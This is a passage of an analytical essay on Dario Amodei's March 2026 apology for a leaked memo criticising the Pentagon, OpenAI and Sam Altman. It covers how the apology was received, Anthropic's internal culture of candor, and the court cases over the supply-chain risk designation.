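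Other events soon made a reversal harder. Once the letters arrived, Amodei said that Anthropic had "no choice" but to go to court, and the company sued on 9 March. Responding to the lawsuit that day, Michael saw little chance of resuming negotiations, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Official Sees Little Chance to Revive Anthropic AI Deal* (2026). The memo did not make Amodei permanently unwelcome in Washington, however. On 17 April he met senior White House officials to discuss how the government might work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the company called the discussions "productive and constructive."

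## What the apology withdrew and what it left standing

Amodei's statement of 5 March was mostly about the supply-chain risk designation. In the first six of its nine paragraphs, he confirmed that the Pentagon's letter had arrived, said Anthropic would challenge it in court, reassured customers and defended the red lines. The apology is the seventh paragraph and makes up a little over a fifth of the text. Amodei also apologized in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, which the magazine planned to air on 6 March, according to Geo News' *Anthropic CEO apologizes after Pentagon labels AI lab 'supply-chain risk'*.

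Amodei sounded sorrier in the interview than in his written statement. But neither the statement nor the published reports of the interview show him calling any specific claim in the memo wrong.

### The wording of the apology

Amodei began by apologizing "directly for a post internal to the company" and then denied that Anthropic had leaked it. He didn't dispute writing the memo or the accuracy of The Information's quotations, so the denial at least confirms that the memo is genuine. By adding that Anthropic had no interest in escalating, he also conceded that the memo's publication had made things worse.

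He then listed three events that came a few hours before he wrote the memo: Trump's post removing Anthropic from federal systems, Hegseth's post about the designation, and the announcement of OpenAI's deal. He offered these as mitigating circumstances, which is fair, since Hegseth's order, taken literally, threatened the company's survival. The events may explain the phrase "Twitter morons," but they don't explain the argument about what a model can detect about its data, which Anthropic's staff had presumably worked out well before that Friday.

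Amodei also included a small dig in the list, describing the OpenAI deal as one "which even OpenAI later characterized as confusing." He may have been holding back, since "confusing" is milder than Altman's own words, "opportunistic and sloppy." Still, the apology was an odd place to remind readers that his rival had botched its announcement.

After calling it "a difficult day for the company," Amodei wrote, "I apologize for the tone of the post." He conceded that the memo was harsh, but not that it was inaccurate. He probably chose the word "tone" deliberately, since thezvi estimates that he took about 30 hours to draft the apology, and he was preparing to sue the government at the time.

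The next sentence, "It does not reflect my careful or considered views," covers the memo's content as well as its manner, and is the closest Amodei came in writing to taking the memo back.

His last point was that the memo, written six days earlier, was "an out-of-date assessment of the current situation." Some of it was out of date. OpenAI had added limits on domestic surveillance on 2 March, and Michael had told Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were very close. Claude had risen from second to first place in the App Store the day after the memo.

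But much of the memo was about past events, and six days hadn't made that account out of date. The Brockmans had still given $25 million. Hegseth could still change the policy on autonomous weapons by himself, and a language model still couldn't determine where a table of phone records came from. Amodei's belief that the administration disliked Anthropic had more evidence behind it on 5 March than on 27 February, because Hegseth had carried out his threat by then.

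### Why a general disavowal withdraws no particular claim

Amodei's statement that the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views" does not identify which of its about ten claims, if any, he withdrew. It would be true if he rejected one claim, wanted to qualify one, or stood by them all and regretted only the insults. It therefore does not commit him to retracting the whole memo, though a reader could easily take it that way.

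Suppose a diner posts an angry review saying the soup was cold, the bill included a bottle of wine she never ordered, and the owner is a crook. A week later she apologizes for the tone and writes that the review didn't reflect her considered views. Most people would assume she no longer thinks the owner is a crook, but they still wouldn't know whether the soup was cold.

People do hear such a sentence as a retreat, and Amodei must have expected them to. He also had reasons to stay vague. To list the claims he withdrew, he would have had to repeat the insults under his own name, and readers would have assumed he stood by anything he left out. The government's lawyers could have quoted him in court if he had written that the administration bore Anthropic no ill will, while repeating his claim that it did would probably have ended whatever remained of the talks. A general disavowal avoided all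 these risks, though nothing public shows how he weighed them.

Journalists differed on what Amodei had apologized for. Axios called it an apology for a memo "criticizing Trump." Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, wrote that Amodei had "walked back" the memo. The New York Sun's *Anthropic CEO Apologizes to Administration Over Leaked Memo* named the administration as the recipient. In the apology, Amodei mentioned Trump only as the author of a Truth Social post, did not mention OpenAI's staff, and did not address anyone by name.

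### The Economist interview

"I want to completely apologise for this memo," Amodei told Minton Beddoes. This is broader than apologizing for the tone, but it is not a retraction. Someone can apologize completely for a remark that was true, such as telling a colleague in front of the whole office that his project had failed. "Completely" describes how sorry Amodei was, so we can't tell from it which of his claims he had stopped believing.

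According to NDTV, Amodei called the crisis one of the most "disorienting" times in Anthropic's history and said the memo was not a "considered or refined" version of his thinking. NDTV also reports that he apologized for how he had handled the negotiations, but it doesn't quote him on that. TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei publicly apologizes for leaked internal memo criticizing Pentagon* (2026) adds that he described the memo as an unpolished Slack message, written in the informal style he uses with employees.

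This is believable, because Albergotti reports that Amodei had shared his thoughts openly on Slack since Anthropic's early days and trusted employees to keep them confidential. People exaggerate in such messages and don't check every word, but they are also franker than in a statement they expect officials and judges to read. The Information drew a similar contrast between the memo and Amodei's restraint in public while Michael was insulting him on X. The memo may show what Amodei believed that night better than the statement does, though it is probably a worse guide to what he would defend after reflection.

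When asked whether he would apologize to Trump, Amodei answered, "I've apologised to the people that I'm talking to," and said he was happy to speak to others in the administration. TBPN Digest identifies the people he had apologized to as his contacts at the Defense Department. It made sense to start with them because he needed to reach an agreement with them. But he avoided the question about Trump, whose treatment of Anthropic he had attributed partly to a lack of "dictator-style praise."

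In his most specific remark, he told The Economist that OpenAI may have "improved" the terms of its contract since the original deal, and that he hoped the two sides could find common ground. This softens one of the memo's criticisms and fits his written statement that the memo was out of date. But the criticism could still have been right when he made it, because if OpenAI improved its terms on 2 March, they had been worse on 27 February, which is what he had told his staff. The amendment did not change the weapons clause, so he had no new reason to change his mind about that.

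Amodei expected the designation to do limited damage to Anthropic's business, and he had said much the same before the leak. Fortune (2026) quotes him telling CBS that "the impact of this designation is fairly small" and "We're gonna be fine." Yet he also told The Economist that he was going to court to prevent a "chilling" effect on the business, and Anthropic later estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. These positions are compatible because the formal designation was narrow, while the estimate also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's post. But Amodei had reason to reassure customers, while his lawyers had reason to emphasize the harm. In October 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic's stock market filing named both the Pentagon feud and Amodei's reputation as risk factors, in a list broad enough to include the end of humanity.

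### The memo's claims compared with the apology

The table covers the memo's main claims. "Unmentioned" means Amodei did not address the claim in the statement or in the published reports of the interview.

| Claim in the memo | Amodei's response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract rules out very little | OpenAI may have "improved" the terms since | Softened |
| Safety layers for military use are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" | None | Unmentioned |
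| Palantir offered a product meant to placate employees | None | Unmentioned |
| The Pentagon asked Anthropic to delete a phrase on bulk acquired data, which was "very suspicious" | None on the phrase; he called the later talks "productive" | Unmentioned |
| Hegseth can change the policy on autonomous weapons alone | None | Unmentioned |
| Altman told "straight up lies" that fit a "pattern of behavior" | None | Unmentioned |
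| OpenAI cared about placating employees, Anthropic about preventing abuses | None | Unmentioned |
| OpenAI's staff are "gullible" and its supporters are "Twitter morons" | The general apology for tone | Softened by implication |
| The administration dislikes Anthropic partly because it gave Trump no money or praise | He apologized to Pentagon contacts but didn't discuss the claim | Unmentioned |
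| Anthropic held its red lines | He defended both of them again | Repeated |

Amodei did not explicitly retract any of these claims. The insults come closest to being retracted. "Twitter morons" expresses little except contempt, so apologizing for the tone takes back nearly all of it. But "gullible" was based on a theory about selection effects, which Amodei could still believe while regretting the word.

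The same test works on the other harsh passages. Without "dictator-style," the sentence about praise becomes a claim that Altman had praised Trump and Anthropic had not, and Altman certainly had. A milder version of "straight up lies" would be that Altman misled people about how closely his limits matched Anthropic's, and there is decent evidence for that. An apology for tone therefore leaves most of the memo's accusations in place.

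Amodei may no longer have believed all of these claims by 5 March. For example, he may have privately dropped the theory about donations once Michael seemed willing to make a deal. But the apology isn't evidence that he did, and it doesn't prove that any particular claim in the memo was false.

### OpenAI, its staff and Altman

Amodei named OpenAI twice in the statement, both times in the clause about its confusing deal. He didn't mention Altman or the company's employees. He seems to have been more careful in the interview. TBPN Digest reports that he referred to OpenAI only as another AI model provider when he discussed the deal.

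The only recipients Amodei identified in his public apology were government officials, so it covered OpenAI only through his general regret about the memo. This is a gap, because much of the memo was about OpenAI, and some of the employees he had called gullible had signed letters supporting Anthropic's position. They had a better claim to an apology than Hegseth did. Amodei may have apologized to some of them privately, but the reports of his apology don't mention it.

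The most likely reason is that the government could do Anthropic far more harm. An apology to Altman would also have been awkward if Amodei still thought Altman had lied, but he could tell a Pentagon official he was sorry about the memo and still disagree about the contract.

### The offer, the shared aims and the lawsuit

After the apology, Amodei offered to supply Anthropic's models to the Pentagon and the rest of the national security community "at nominal cost," with support from the company's engineers. The offer would last until the switch to other suppliers was complete, unless the government ended it sooner. Only the price was new, because he had already promised on 26 February to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

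The offer was useful to the military, which was still using Claude for operations in Iran that Thursday night, according to an Axios source. It also helped Anthropic by making Hegseth's accusation that the company was holding troops hostage to its ideology harder to sustain, since Anthropic was offering to keep working almost for free while the military replaced it. Amodei did not offer to give up either red line.

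Amodei ended the apology by stressing aims Anthropic shared with the Pentagon, such as defending Americans and using AI across the government. He had already spoken this way at the Morgan Stanley conference, before the leak, though in the apology it sounded like part of a reconciliation. His 26 February statement refusing the Pentagon's terms had also opened with his belief in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States.

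The decision to sue comes in the second paragraph, well before the apology. The two are consistent, since a person can regret insulting an official and still think that the official broke the law. But Amodei's legal argument kept part of the memo's complaint in more polite language. He wrote that the statute exists "to protect the government rather than to punish a supplier." In the memo he had accused Altman of making it easier for the administration "to punish us," and on CBS he had called the designation punitive. He no longer discussed why officials might want to punish Anthropic, but he still implied that they were doing so.

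### Amodei's later remarks on OpenAI

In a June 2026 interview, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Amodei why he had left OpenAI. According to the transcript of *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that disagreements about safety were not enough to make someone leave, and that people at Anthropic disagreed with him too. He said the problem came "when you feel that they're not honest" and "when you see disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty."

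This is close to the memo's charge that Altman's conduct fit a "pattern of behavior," but Amodei was explaining a decision from 2020, and he didn't name Altman or repeat the claim that Altman had lied about the Pentagon deal. He also said he was "completely at peace" with the two companies going separate ways.

But some of his other answers were about the present. Chang pointed out that Amodei didn't like Altman and asked how the public could trust AI companies to cooperate on existential risk. Amodei replied that some of their leaders were much more trustworthy than others. He said he had known Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for 15 years and had worked with him on a number of issues. He thought the trustworthy companies should band together until the untrustworthy ones had to adopt the same standards. He said that some companies "grudgingly do the right thing while trying to pretend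 they're doing something different." When Chang asked how it felt to surpass his "arch rival," he said that other companies sometimes "copy us while they're attacking us."

Amodei was more diplomatic about the summit in New Delhi, where he and Altman had not joined hands. He blamed the organizers, who had changed the order of the line at the last minute and then told everyone to hold hands. Chang objected that everyone else had managed to hold hands.

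In the June interview, Amodei insulted nobody's intelligence and mostly avoided names, which fits an apology for tone. But the interview doesn't fit the idea that he had disowned his view of OpenAI's honesty. He was speaking on camera to a journalist and could no longer blame a few chaotic hours. If the charge of dishonesty was not his considered view in March, it seems to have become one by June.

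More likely, it had been his view for years. Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people for a September 2026 article in The Atlantic, which 龙 summarized in Chinese in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. Roose reports that while Amodei still worked at OpenAI, he began recording occasions when he thought Altman had misled him. During the private test of GPT-3, an early language model, Amodei asked for the list of approved customers and Altman sent him one. Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. Several people told Roose that the two men still despise each other.

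This is only Amodei's side of old disputes, but it suggests that his distrust of Altman was one of the most carefully considered opinions in the memo, even though he expressed it carelessly that night.

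## How the apology was received

Amodei's apology did not restart the contract talks. After Amodei published it on 5 March, Emil Michael wrote on X that he wanted "to end all speculation" and that there was "no active" negotiation with Anthropic, as Nolan reports. The day before, Michael had told Amodei that the two sides were very close. Outside the government, even people who thought Anthropic was right about the red lines disagreed about the apology.

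### The government's response

Michael's post is compatible with Amodei's statement, because Amodei wrote that the two sides "had been having productive conversations," not that they were still talking. But the statement could have led readers to think a deal was near, and Michael seems to have wanted to correct that impression.

Michael also gave Pirate Wires an interview on 5 March, in which he accused Anthropic of leaking the contract talks to the press as an "info op" aimed at "recruiting OpenAI's researchers" and "winning the consumer who's anti-Trump." He was referring to news reports that went back to January. The memo would have been a strange recruiting tool, since Amodei had called OpenAI's staff gullible in it. But Michael's suspicion that Anthropic had been briefing reporters for two months may explain why Amodei's denial of leaking the memo did so little good.

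Trump told Politico the same day, apparently before the apology came out, that he had fired Anthropic "like dogs, because they shouldn't have done that," according to Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Fired Anthropic ‘Like Dogs’*. "That" may refer to the memo, which had been public for a day, or to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms.

The following week, The Daily Beast's *Trump Plots Petty Revenge on CEO Who Called Him ‘Dictator’* (2026) linked the memo to a planned executive order that would remove Claude from all federal operations. Axios had reported the planned order, but the revenge motive was mostly The Daily Beast's interpretation. On 27 February, before Amodei wrote the memo, Trump had already told every agency to stop using Claude, so the order would largely have formalized an earlier decision. A White House official called discussion of possible orders "speculation."

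The White House spokesperson, Liz Huston, said Trump would not let a "radical left, woke company" endanger national security by dictating how the military operates. Michael made a similar argument on Alex Marlow's show on 11 March. According to Conservatively Speakin's *They Wanted to Call the Shots* (2026), he said Anthropic "wanted to get in between the command structure and the warfighter." Officials had been making this argument about who controls the military's tools since before the memo was written.

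In private, officials were apparently angrier about the memo. Albergotti reports that the White House had been working on a way to calm the dispute, and that the memo left the administration "furious" and encouraged it to carry out the designation. That last claim can't be quite right, because Hegseth signed the designation the day before the leak, but the anger could have made him less willing to withdraw it.

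Officials also had a legal reason to keep quiet about the memo. Anthropic argued in its lawsuit that the government may not "punish a company for its protected speech," so an official who admitted resenting the memo would have helped Anthropic's case. Their silence in those first days is therefore poor evidence of how they felt.

### Arguments for and against the apology

thezvi called the 5 March statement "excellent," although he thought the designation was illegal and had attacked it in far harsher terms than Amodei did. In his view most of the memo was a correct technical explanation, some of it was reasonable guesswork, and a few "ill-considered" remarks had caused the damage. He hoped the statement would help to de-escalate the dispute. He also defended the time Amodei took over it, at a moment when "everyone was screaming" for an apology, and thought both sides had made things worse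 by rushing.

thezvi made another point that supports apologizing, though he made it about the designation. He warned people not to describe the narrow wording of the formal letter as a retreat, because the Pentagon "cannot see itself as backing down, or it will do even worse things." If that is right, an official who wants to end the dispute needs a way to do it without looking weak. An apology helps, because the official can tell Hegseth that Amodei has said sorry, and nobody has to admit that the designation was a mistake.

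Newcomer, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic's Poorly Timed Truth-Telling*, defended the memo's content more strongly. They thought Amodei's explanation of the administration's hostility was "obviously true," since chief executives clearly regarded courting Trump as necessary for doing business. Even Keith Rabois, whom they describe as a Trump loyalist, had conceded this to them. But this is evidence of what executives believe about the administration, not of why the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Executives might keep courting Trump even if he rarely rewards them for it.

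They objected to the timing. The conflict had seemed to be heading for an "off-ramp," and the memo then looked like "a thumb in the administration's eye." This is a fair description of the effect, but Amodei wrote the memo on 27 February, when no way out of the conflict was in sight, and he didn't choose to have it published on 4 March.

Techdirt editor Mike Masnick objected to the apology, calling it "individually rational and collectively dystopian" in *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026). He argued that a company had politely listed its services to officials who were trying to destroy it, and that readers had come to regard this as normal. Masnick pointed out that only Congress can rename the Department of Defense, and he took Amodei's use of "Department of War" as a sign of submission. He thought that in six days Amodei had gone from defending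 principles to boasting about "supporting frontline warfighters."

That part of Masnick's argument is weak, because Amodei had been just as polite to the Pentagon before the apology, when he refused Hegseth's demand. He used the same name in the title of his 26 February statement of refusal, and he also expressed pride in Anthropic's military work at the time.

Masnick's argument about the memo was stronger. He wrote that it "appeared to be *accurate*," since OpenAI had rewritten its contract to address many of Amodei's concerns, and he complained that accuracy had become "a liability." The amendment supports Amodei's criticism of the original contract, though not his accusation of "straight up lies" or his insult to OpenAI's staff, which were the easiest parts to apologize for. But the apology was so general that readers could assume the criticism of the contract was wrong too.

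In *When Knees Buckle, then Bend, then Break*, Siegler found the Economist interview painful to watch. He compared Amodei to Theon Greyjoy, the *Game of Thrones* character whose captor tortures him into becoming a cringing servant named Reek. But he didn't blame Amodei for giving in. He wrote that Amodei "had no choice" and that "his mistake was in thinking that he did."

Some people who had broadly supported Anthropic were upset by the memo rather than the apology. Nolan reports that several of them criticized it publicly, and that critics pointed to the many OpenAI employees who had signed letters backing Anthropic's red lines. Amodei's statement did little to satisfy this group because he didn't mention those employees.

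Gregory Allen, a senior adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the government should let the matter go. According to TBPN Digest's summary of his interview with Stratechery, Allen argued that in the years since Google's employees revolted over Project Maven, Amodei had persuaded a generation of AI researchers who distrusted the military to support defense work, including the development of autonomous weapons. Allen considered this a rare achievement and warned that punishing Amodei for one leaked message could do lasting damage to the technology industry's ties with the military.

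Under Allen's argument, an official could find the memo insulting and still decide that the support of Anthropic's researchers mattered more than an apology. The argument applies best to the decision not to resume talks, because the designation came before the leak.

### What happened after the apology

Amodei apologized for his manner but still refused the Pentagon's demand and kept both red lines. He announced in the same statement that he would go to court, and Anthropic sued four days later. If the apology was a submission, the company should have gone on to give up more, and it did not. Siegler was therefore wrong that Amodei had no choice, or at least wrong about how much he had given away.

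There is also little sign that the apology lost Anthropic supporters. Newcomer and colleagues quote Anthropic executive Mike Krieger as saying that more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude, though most of that surge came before the apology. By August, *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, put the company's reported annualized revenue at $70 billion, compared with about $19 billion in early March. Better products surely explain most of that growth, but a serious loss of goodwill would probably have shown up somewhere.

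The apology did not calm the dispute as hoped. When the lawsuit was filed on 9 March, Michael told Bloomberg that it was an "expected reaction" and would not change the Pentagon's decision. In June, after the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, Hegseth posted that his department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever," a remark Fortune (2026) described as a victory lap. He added that every passing day proved it was the right move.

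Some people below Hegseth did want a deal. Late in March, Axios reported that leaders inside the government wanted Claude for warfare and cyber defense, and that sources on both sides still saw a way to an agreement. Almost everyone else involved told Axios that without Hegseth and Amodei, Claude would be the military's default AI. This suggests that the two men's relationship was one obstacle to a deal, and that the apology was aimed at it but wasn't enough to remove it.

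Axios also suggested that Anthropic might help its case by donating to Trump Accounts, a program that gives $1,000 to newborns whose parents enroll. Brad Gerstner, an Anthropic investor who helped design the program, could act as a middleman. Amodei had written in the memo that Anthropic was disliked partly because it hadn't given money to Trump. That theory looks less paranoid given that well-connected people were now discussing a donation to a program bearing the president's name as part of a settlement over military contracts. The comparison is imperfect, because Trump Accounts benefit children and are not a campaign fund.

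The White House was more flexible than the Pentagon. In June, Trump told Axios (2026) that he might have considered Anthropic a national security threat "a week ago" but no longer did. He left the G7 summit thinking Amodei was "nice" and "smart," and praised him for responding "very quickly" to the government's concerns about a flaw in Anthropic's models. Officials had earlier felt that the company's leaders dismissed those concerns.

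Trump didn't credit the March apology, and his good opinion may not have lasted. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he attacked Amodei in September and called him a "perfect little angel." Still, the June episode suggests that Trump's view of Anthropic depended a good deal on how Amodei treated him, which is a reason to think an apology was worth trying, even if it had no visible effect.

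Amodei was probably right to apologize, because he had insulted people who didn't deserve it. He lost some dignity and made it less clear which criticisms he stood by, but he conceded nothing on the red lines. The apology seems to have helped only a little. The administration might have treated Anthropic even worse without it, but there is no good way to check.

### Candor with staff

On 26 February, the day before Amodei wrote the memo, Fortune (2026) published an article about how openly he talks to his employees. Every two weeks he brings a three- or four-page document and speaks to the company for an hour about strategy, geopolitics and the AI industry. Employees call these talks Dario Vision Quests. He also writes at length on the company's internal Slack and avoids what he calls "corpo speak." He says his aim is "to get a reputation for telling the company the truth about what's happening"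 (quoted in Meyer, *Mission as Management*).

Amodei's long messages had rarely caused trouble before. Heath (2026), in *Dario's big leak*, could find only two that had reached the press: the February memo and a note from the previous summer about seeking investors in the Middle East.

Amodei was much more guarded at OpenAI. According to 凤凰网, which translated a profile by The Information, he wrote memos there on a computer with no network connection and handed printed copies to colleagues. He also made many of his team's Slack channels private. He was worried then that dangerous technical information would leak, and he seems to have worried less at Anthropic about leaks of his opinions of other people.

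Albergotti argued that the company had outgrown this openness. Amodei had started out as a "wise professor" among a small group of researchers, but by 2026 Anthropic was so large and powerful that anything he wrote could become news. Albergotti thought the memo "would no doubt leak" and that Amodei had little need to write it, because his staff already knew how he felt from his public protest. He considered Amodei a fast learner and didn't want the board to replace him, but he wondered whether Anthropic could "hold onto its soul" if its chief executive became more calculating.

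As a company grows, its messages become more likely to leak, even if its staff are just as loyal as before. If each person who reads a message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing it to a reporter, a message with 100 readers has about a 1% chance of leaking. With 2,000 readers, roughly the number who received the memo, the chance is about 18%. With 3,500, the number of employees Anthropic had by October, it is about 30%.

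Real leaks aren't this random, and Heath's count suggests that Anthropic's employees were unusually discreet. So "no doubt" is too strong, and looks like hindsight. But employees are much more likely to leak an attack on Trump and Altman than a note about product strategy, and leaking the attack does far more harm. An anonymous Anthropic shareholder made this point more bluntly to the New York Post: "I'm risking a lot by saying this all in writing." An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) repeats the remark.

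There is also a good case for candor. Anthropic's employees had just watched the president attack their company, and some of them must have wondered whether their leaders would quietly give in. Albergotti was right that they knew what Amodei felt, but they didn't necessarily know about the phrase on bulk acquired data, or why he thought OpenAI's safeguards wouldn't work. He couldn't easily have explained either in a public statement while he was still hoping to negotiate. Founded's *Inside the $380 billion AI lab, hard decisions are discussed openly* similarly argues that "ambiguity inside the company becomes a liability" once decisions about deploying AI become headlines.

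Open debate also allows employees to correct the boss. Everyone at Anthropic, including Amodei, has a personal Slack channel called a "notebook" that colleagues can read, according to Digital Today. Amol Avasarala, the head of growth, said in April that the company encourages open debate to the point that "people can just argue with Dario," according to The Mainstream's *Anthropic promotes open dissent culture, encourages employees to challenge CEO publicly*. This could have been useful with the memo, since anyone at Anthropic with friends at OpenAI could have told Amodei that many of the people he called gullible were on his side. It isn't publicly known whether anyone did, and he had not publicly corrected the remark by the time the memo leaked.

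Some investors have a less flattering view of how well Amodei listens. 凤凰网 reports that they complained he ignored even experienced technology executives on serious threats to the company, including the fight with the Pentagon. One said he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. Both accounts could be accurate if he enjoys arguing with his researchers but has little patience for his investors.

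Most of the memo's value to employees didn't depend on the insults that made it harmful. Amodei could have explained the contract dispute just as fully without "Twitter morons," "gullible" or "dictator-style." If the technical argument had leaked without them, it would still have been awkward for the Pentagon but would have required little apology. The memo is therefore a better reason to leave insults out of long messages than to stop writing long messages.

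Amodei did not give up writing long Slack memos. In October, Quiroz-Gutierrez still described constant communication and no "corpo speak" in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, and reported that Amodei spends up to 40% of his time on the company's culture. In November, the Washington Post wrote that he leads partly through "long memos posted in Slack," according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). He may have become more careful about what he puts in the memos, but outsiders can't judge that unless more of them leak.

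### The June dispute and the share offering

Opinions from inside Anthropic reached the press again in June, after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order applied to many of Anthropic's own employees, so the company shut off access for everyone. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump’s Model Meddling is Targeted* cites New York Times reporting that some employees were convinced the administration was trying to harm the business. In public, Anthropic told Axios it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership."

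The contrast resembles the one in March between Amodei's private memo and his public statement, but this time Trump was praising Amodei within a week of the order. Reporters had attributed the angry opinions to unnamed employees, whose views an official can dismiss more easily than an insult from the chief executive. OpenAI employees also defended Anthropic in June, so any offense caused by the word "gullible" hadn't ended their support.

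On 26 October Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before first selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Anthropic warned investors that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and that customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy or demand extra protection in their contracts. Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from shareholders who might later claim they weren't warned, so they tend to include anything that could go wrong.

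As Stanciuc reports, citing Politico, Anthropic wrote that its executives' public remarks "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism" from powerful politicians. The quoted passages don't mention the memo or name Trump, but the memo clearly fits that description, as do Amodei's public warnings about jobs. Anthropic listed possible results such as investigations, enforcement that similar rivals would not face, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff.

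Part of the filing is close to what Amodei told his staff in February about the consequences of supporting regulation. Anthropic told investors that its public stance on AI rules could bring closer scrutiny and "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action." It also said it expected to keep funding political groups and speaking out on AI policy. The passages Stanciuc quotes don't mention donations to Trump or praise for him, the two parts of Amodei's explanation that had caused the most trouble.

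## What the court record shows about the memo and its claims

On 9 March 2026, five days after The Information published Amodei's memo, Anthropic filed two lawsuits over its treatment by the government. The government's lawyers later cited the memo as evidence that Anthropic was hostile to the Pentagon, but the memo seems to have had almost no effect on the rulings. The lawsuits do help to check what Amodei had told his staff, because officials had to defend their reasons in court and the two sides' private emails became public.

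### The two lawsuits

Anthropic went to two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two statutes. Challenges to a designation under section 4713 go straight to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic contested that designation there.

Anthropic brought its other claims in the federal district court in San Francisco, before Judge Rita Lin. It asked her to block Trump's order that every federal agency stop using Claude, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors, and Hegseth's designation of the company under section 3252. Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for its speech, given it no chance to defend itself, and gone beyond what the law allowed.

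Lin therefore had to judge the whole campaign against Anthropic, including the two angry posts on social media. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the formal designation, under a statute with a broader definition of supply chain risk. These differences largely explain why the two courts reached opposite results.

### How the government used the memo

Michael cited The Information's article about the memo in a sworn declaration on 17 March, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In a second declaration a week later, he cited "a publicly disclosed message to Anthropic staff," apparently the memo, as one place where Anthropic's leaders had said they would not let the Pentagon cross their red lines.

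The government's lawyer, James Harlow, gave the memo more weight at a hearing on 30 July. Lin asked him which facts suggested that Anthropic might sabotage its models. According to Parloff's notes, Harlow cited among them a "directive within the company that expressed hostility to current DOW leadership." He almost certainly meant the memo, though there is no sign that Amodei gave any instructions in it. Harlow argued that courts may treat speech as evidence of intent, and that the message helped show whether Anthropic saw itself as the Pentagon's partner or its adversary.

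Harlow was right that people's words can be evidence of what they plan to do, but the passages reporters quote don't show Amodei telling his staff to make Claude fail during military operations, or anything similar. Such an instruction would have given the Pentagon an excellent reason to drop Claude. Amodei criticized OpenAI's contract and the administration's motives, and the day before, he had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

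The dates are a bigger problem for the argument, as Lin pointed out in August, because Hegseth had signed the designation the day before the memo appeared. She already had Michael's first declaration when she wrote her March opinion, but she did not mention the memo in her account of the facts or her First Amendment analysis.

Citing the memo was also risky, because it made it look as if the government was punishing Anthropic for its opinions.

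Hegseth made one formal decision after the memo became public. On 3 June he refused to reconsider the section 4713 designation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The memo could have influenced that refusal, but Bot Mutiny's detailed account of the case does not include it among the Pentagon's reasons.

### Lin's opinion of 26 March

On 26 March Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, which blocked the government's measures while the case continued. To get it, Anthropic had to show that it would probably win, and Lin found in a 43-page opinion that it had.

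The main claim was First Amendment retaliation. To prove it, a company must show that the Constitution protects what it said, that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same thing without the speech.

Amodei had written publicly about AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in January and had published his refusal of the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. Lin readily found that the Constitution protected these statements, and the government did not dispute that its measures would discourage others from speaking. On the remaining question of motive, Lin relied on the insults in Trump's and Hegseth's posts and on the risk analysis Michael had written to justify the designation, in which he complained that Anthropic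 had "opted to publicly spat with DoW" and had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press."

Michael dated the analysis 2 March, two days before the memo leaked, so he must have been complaining about Amodei's public statements and the news coverage of January and February, not the memo.

The government replied that it acted because of the contract dispute, and that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had accepted its terms. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called this the wrong question, because the government had to show what it would have done if Anthropic had refused the terms and kept quiet. Anthropic's red lines had been in Claude Gov's terms from the beginning, and the Pentagon had vetted and praised the company while they were in place. Lin thought the Pentagon would presumably have just stopped using Claude in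 an ordinary contract dispute, and she called the government's measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation."

This is a strong argument, but Hegseth had threatened the designation in a private meeting on 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused his terms. The refusal alone could therefore have been enough to provoke him. Lin answered in August that the dispute was already in the news when Hegseth made the threat. Nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply chain risk before the press began covering the talks.

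Lin also found that the government had probably denied Anthropic due process. Except in an emergency, the government must give a company notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a security threat and shutting it out of federal work. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only when the government filed Michael's analysis in court. Lin saw no emergency, because the Pentagon had used Claude on the same terms for about a year and planned to take six months to remove it.

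A chance for Anthropic to respond could have made a real difference. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the model is running on the Pentagon's classified systems, and the government offered nothing to contradict this.

Lin thought that Congress wrote the statute to deal with saboteurs who act in secret, and that nobody could infer sabotage from a supplier openly insisting on its contract terms. Section 3252 also required Hegseth to explain which milder measures he had considered, and he had not done so.

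The injunction didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other suppliers by ordinary means. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency order to suspend the injunction.

### Retaliation compared with donations and praise

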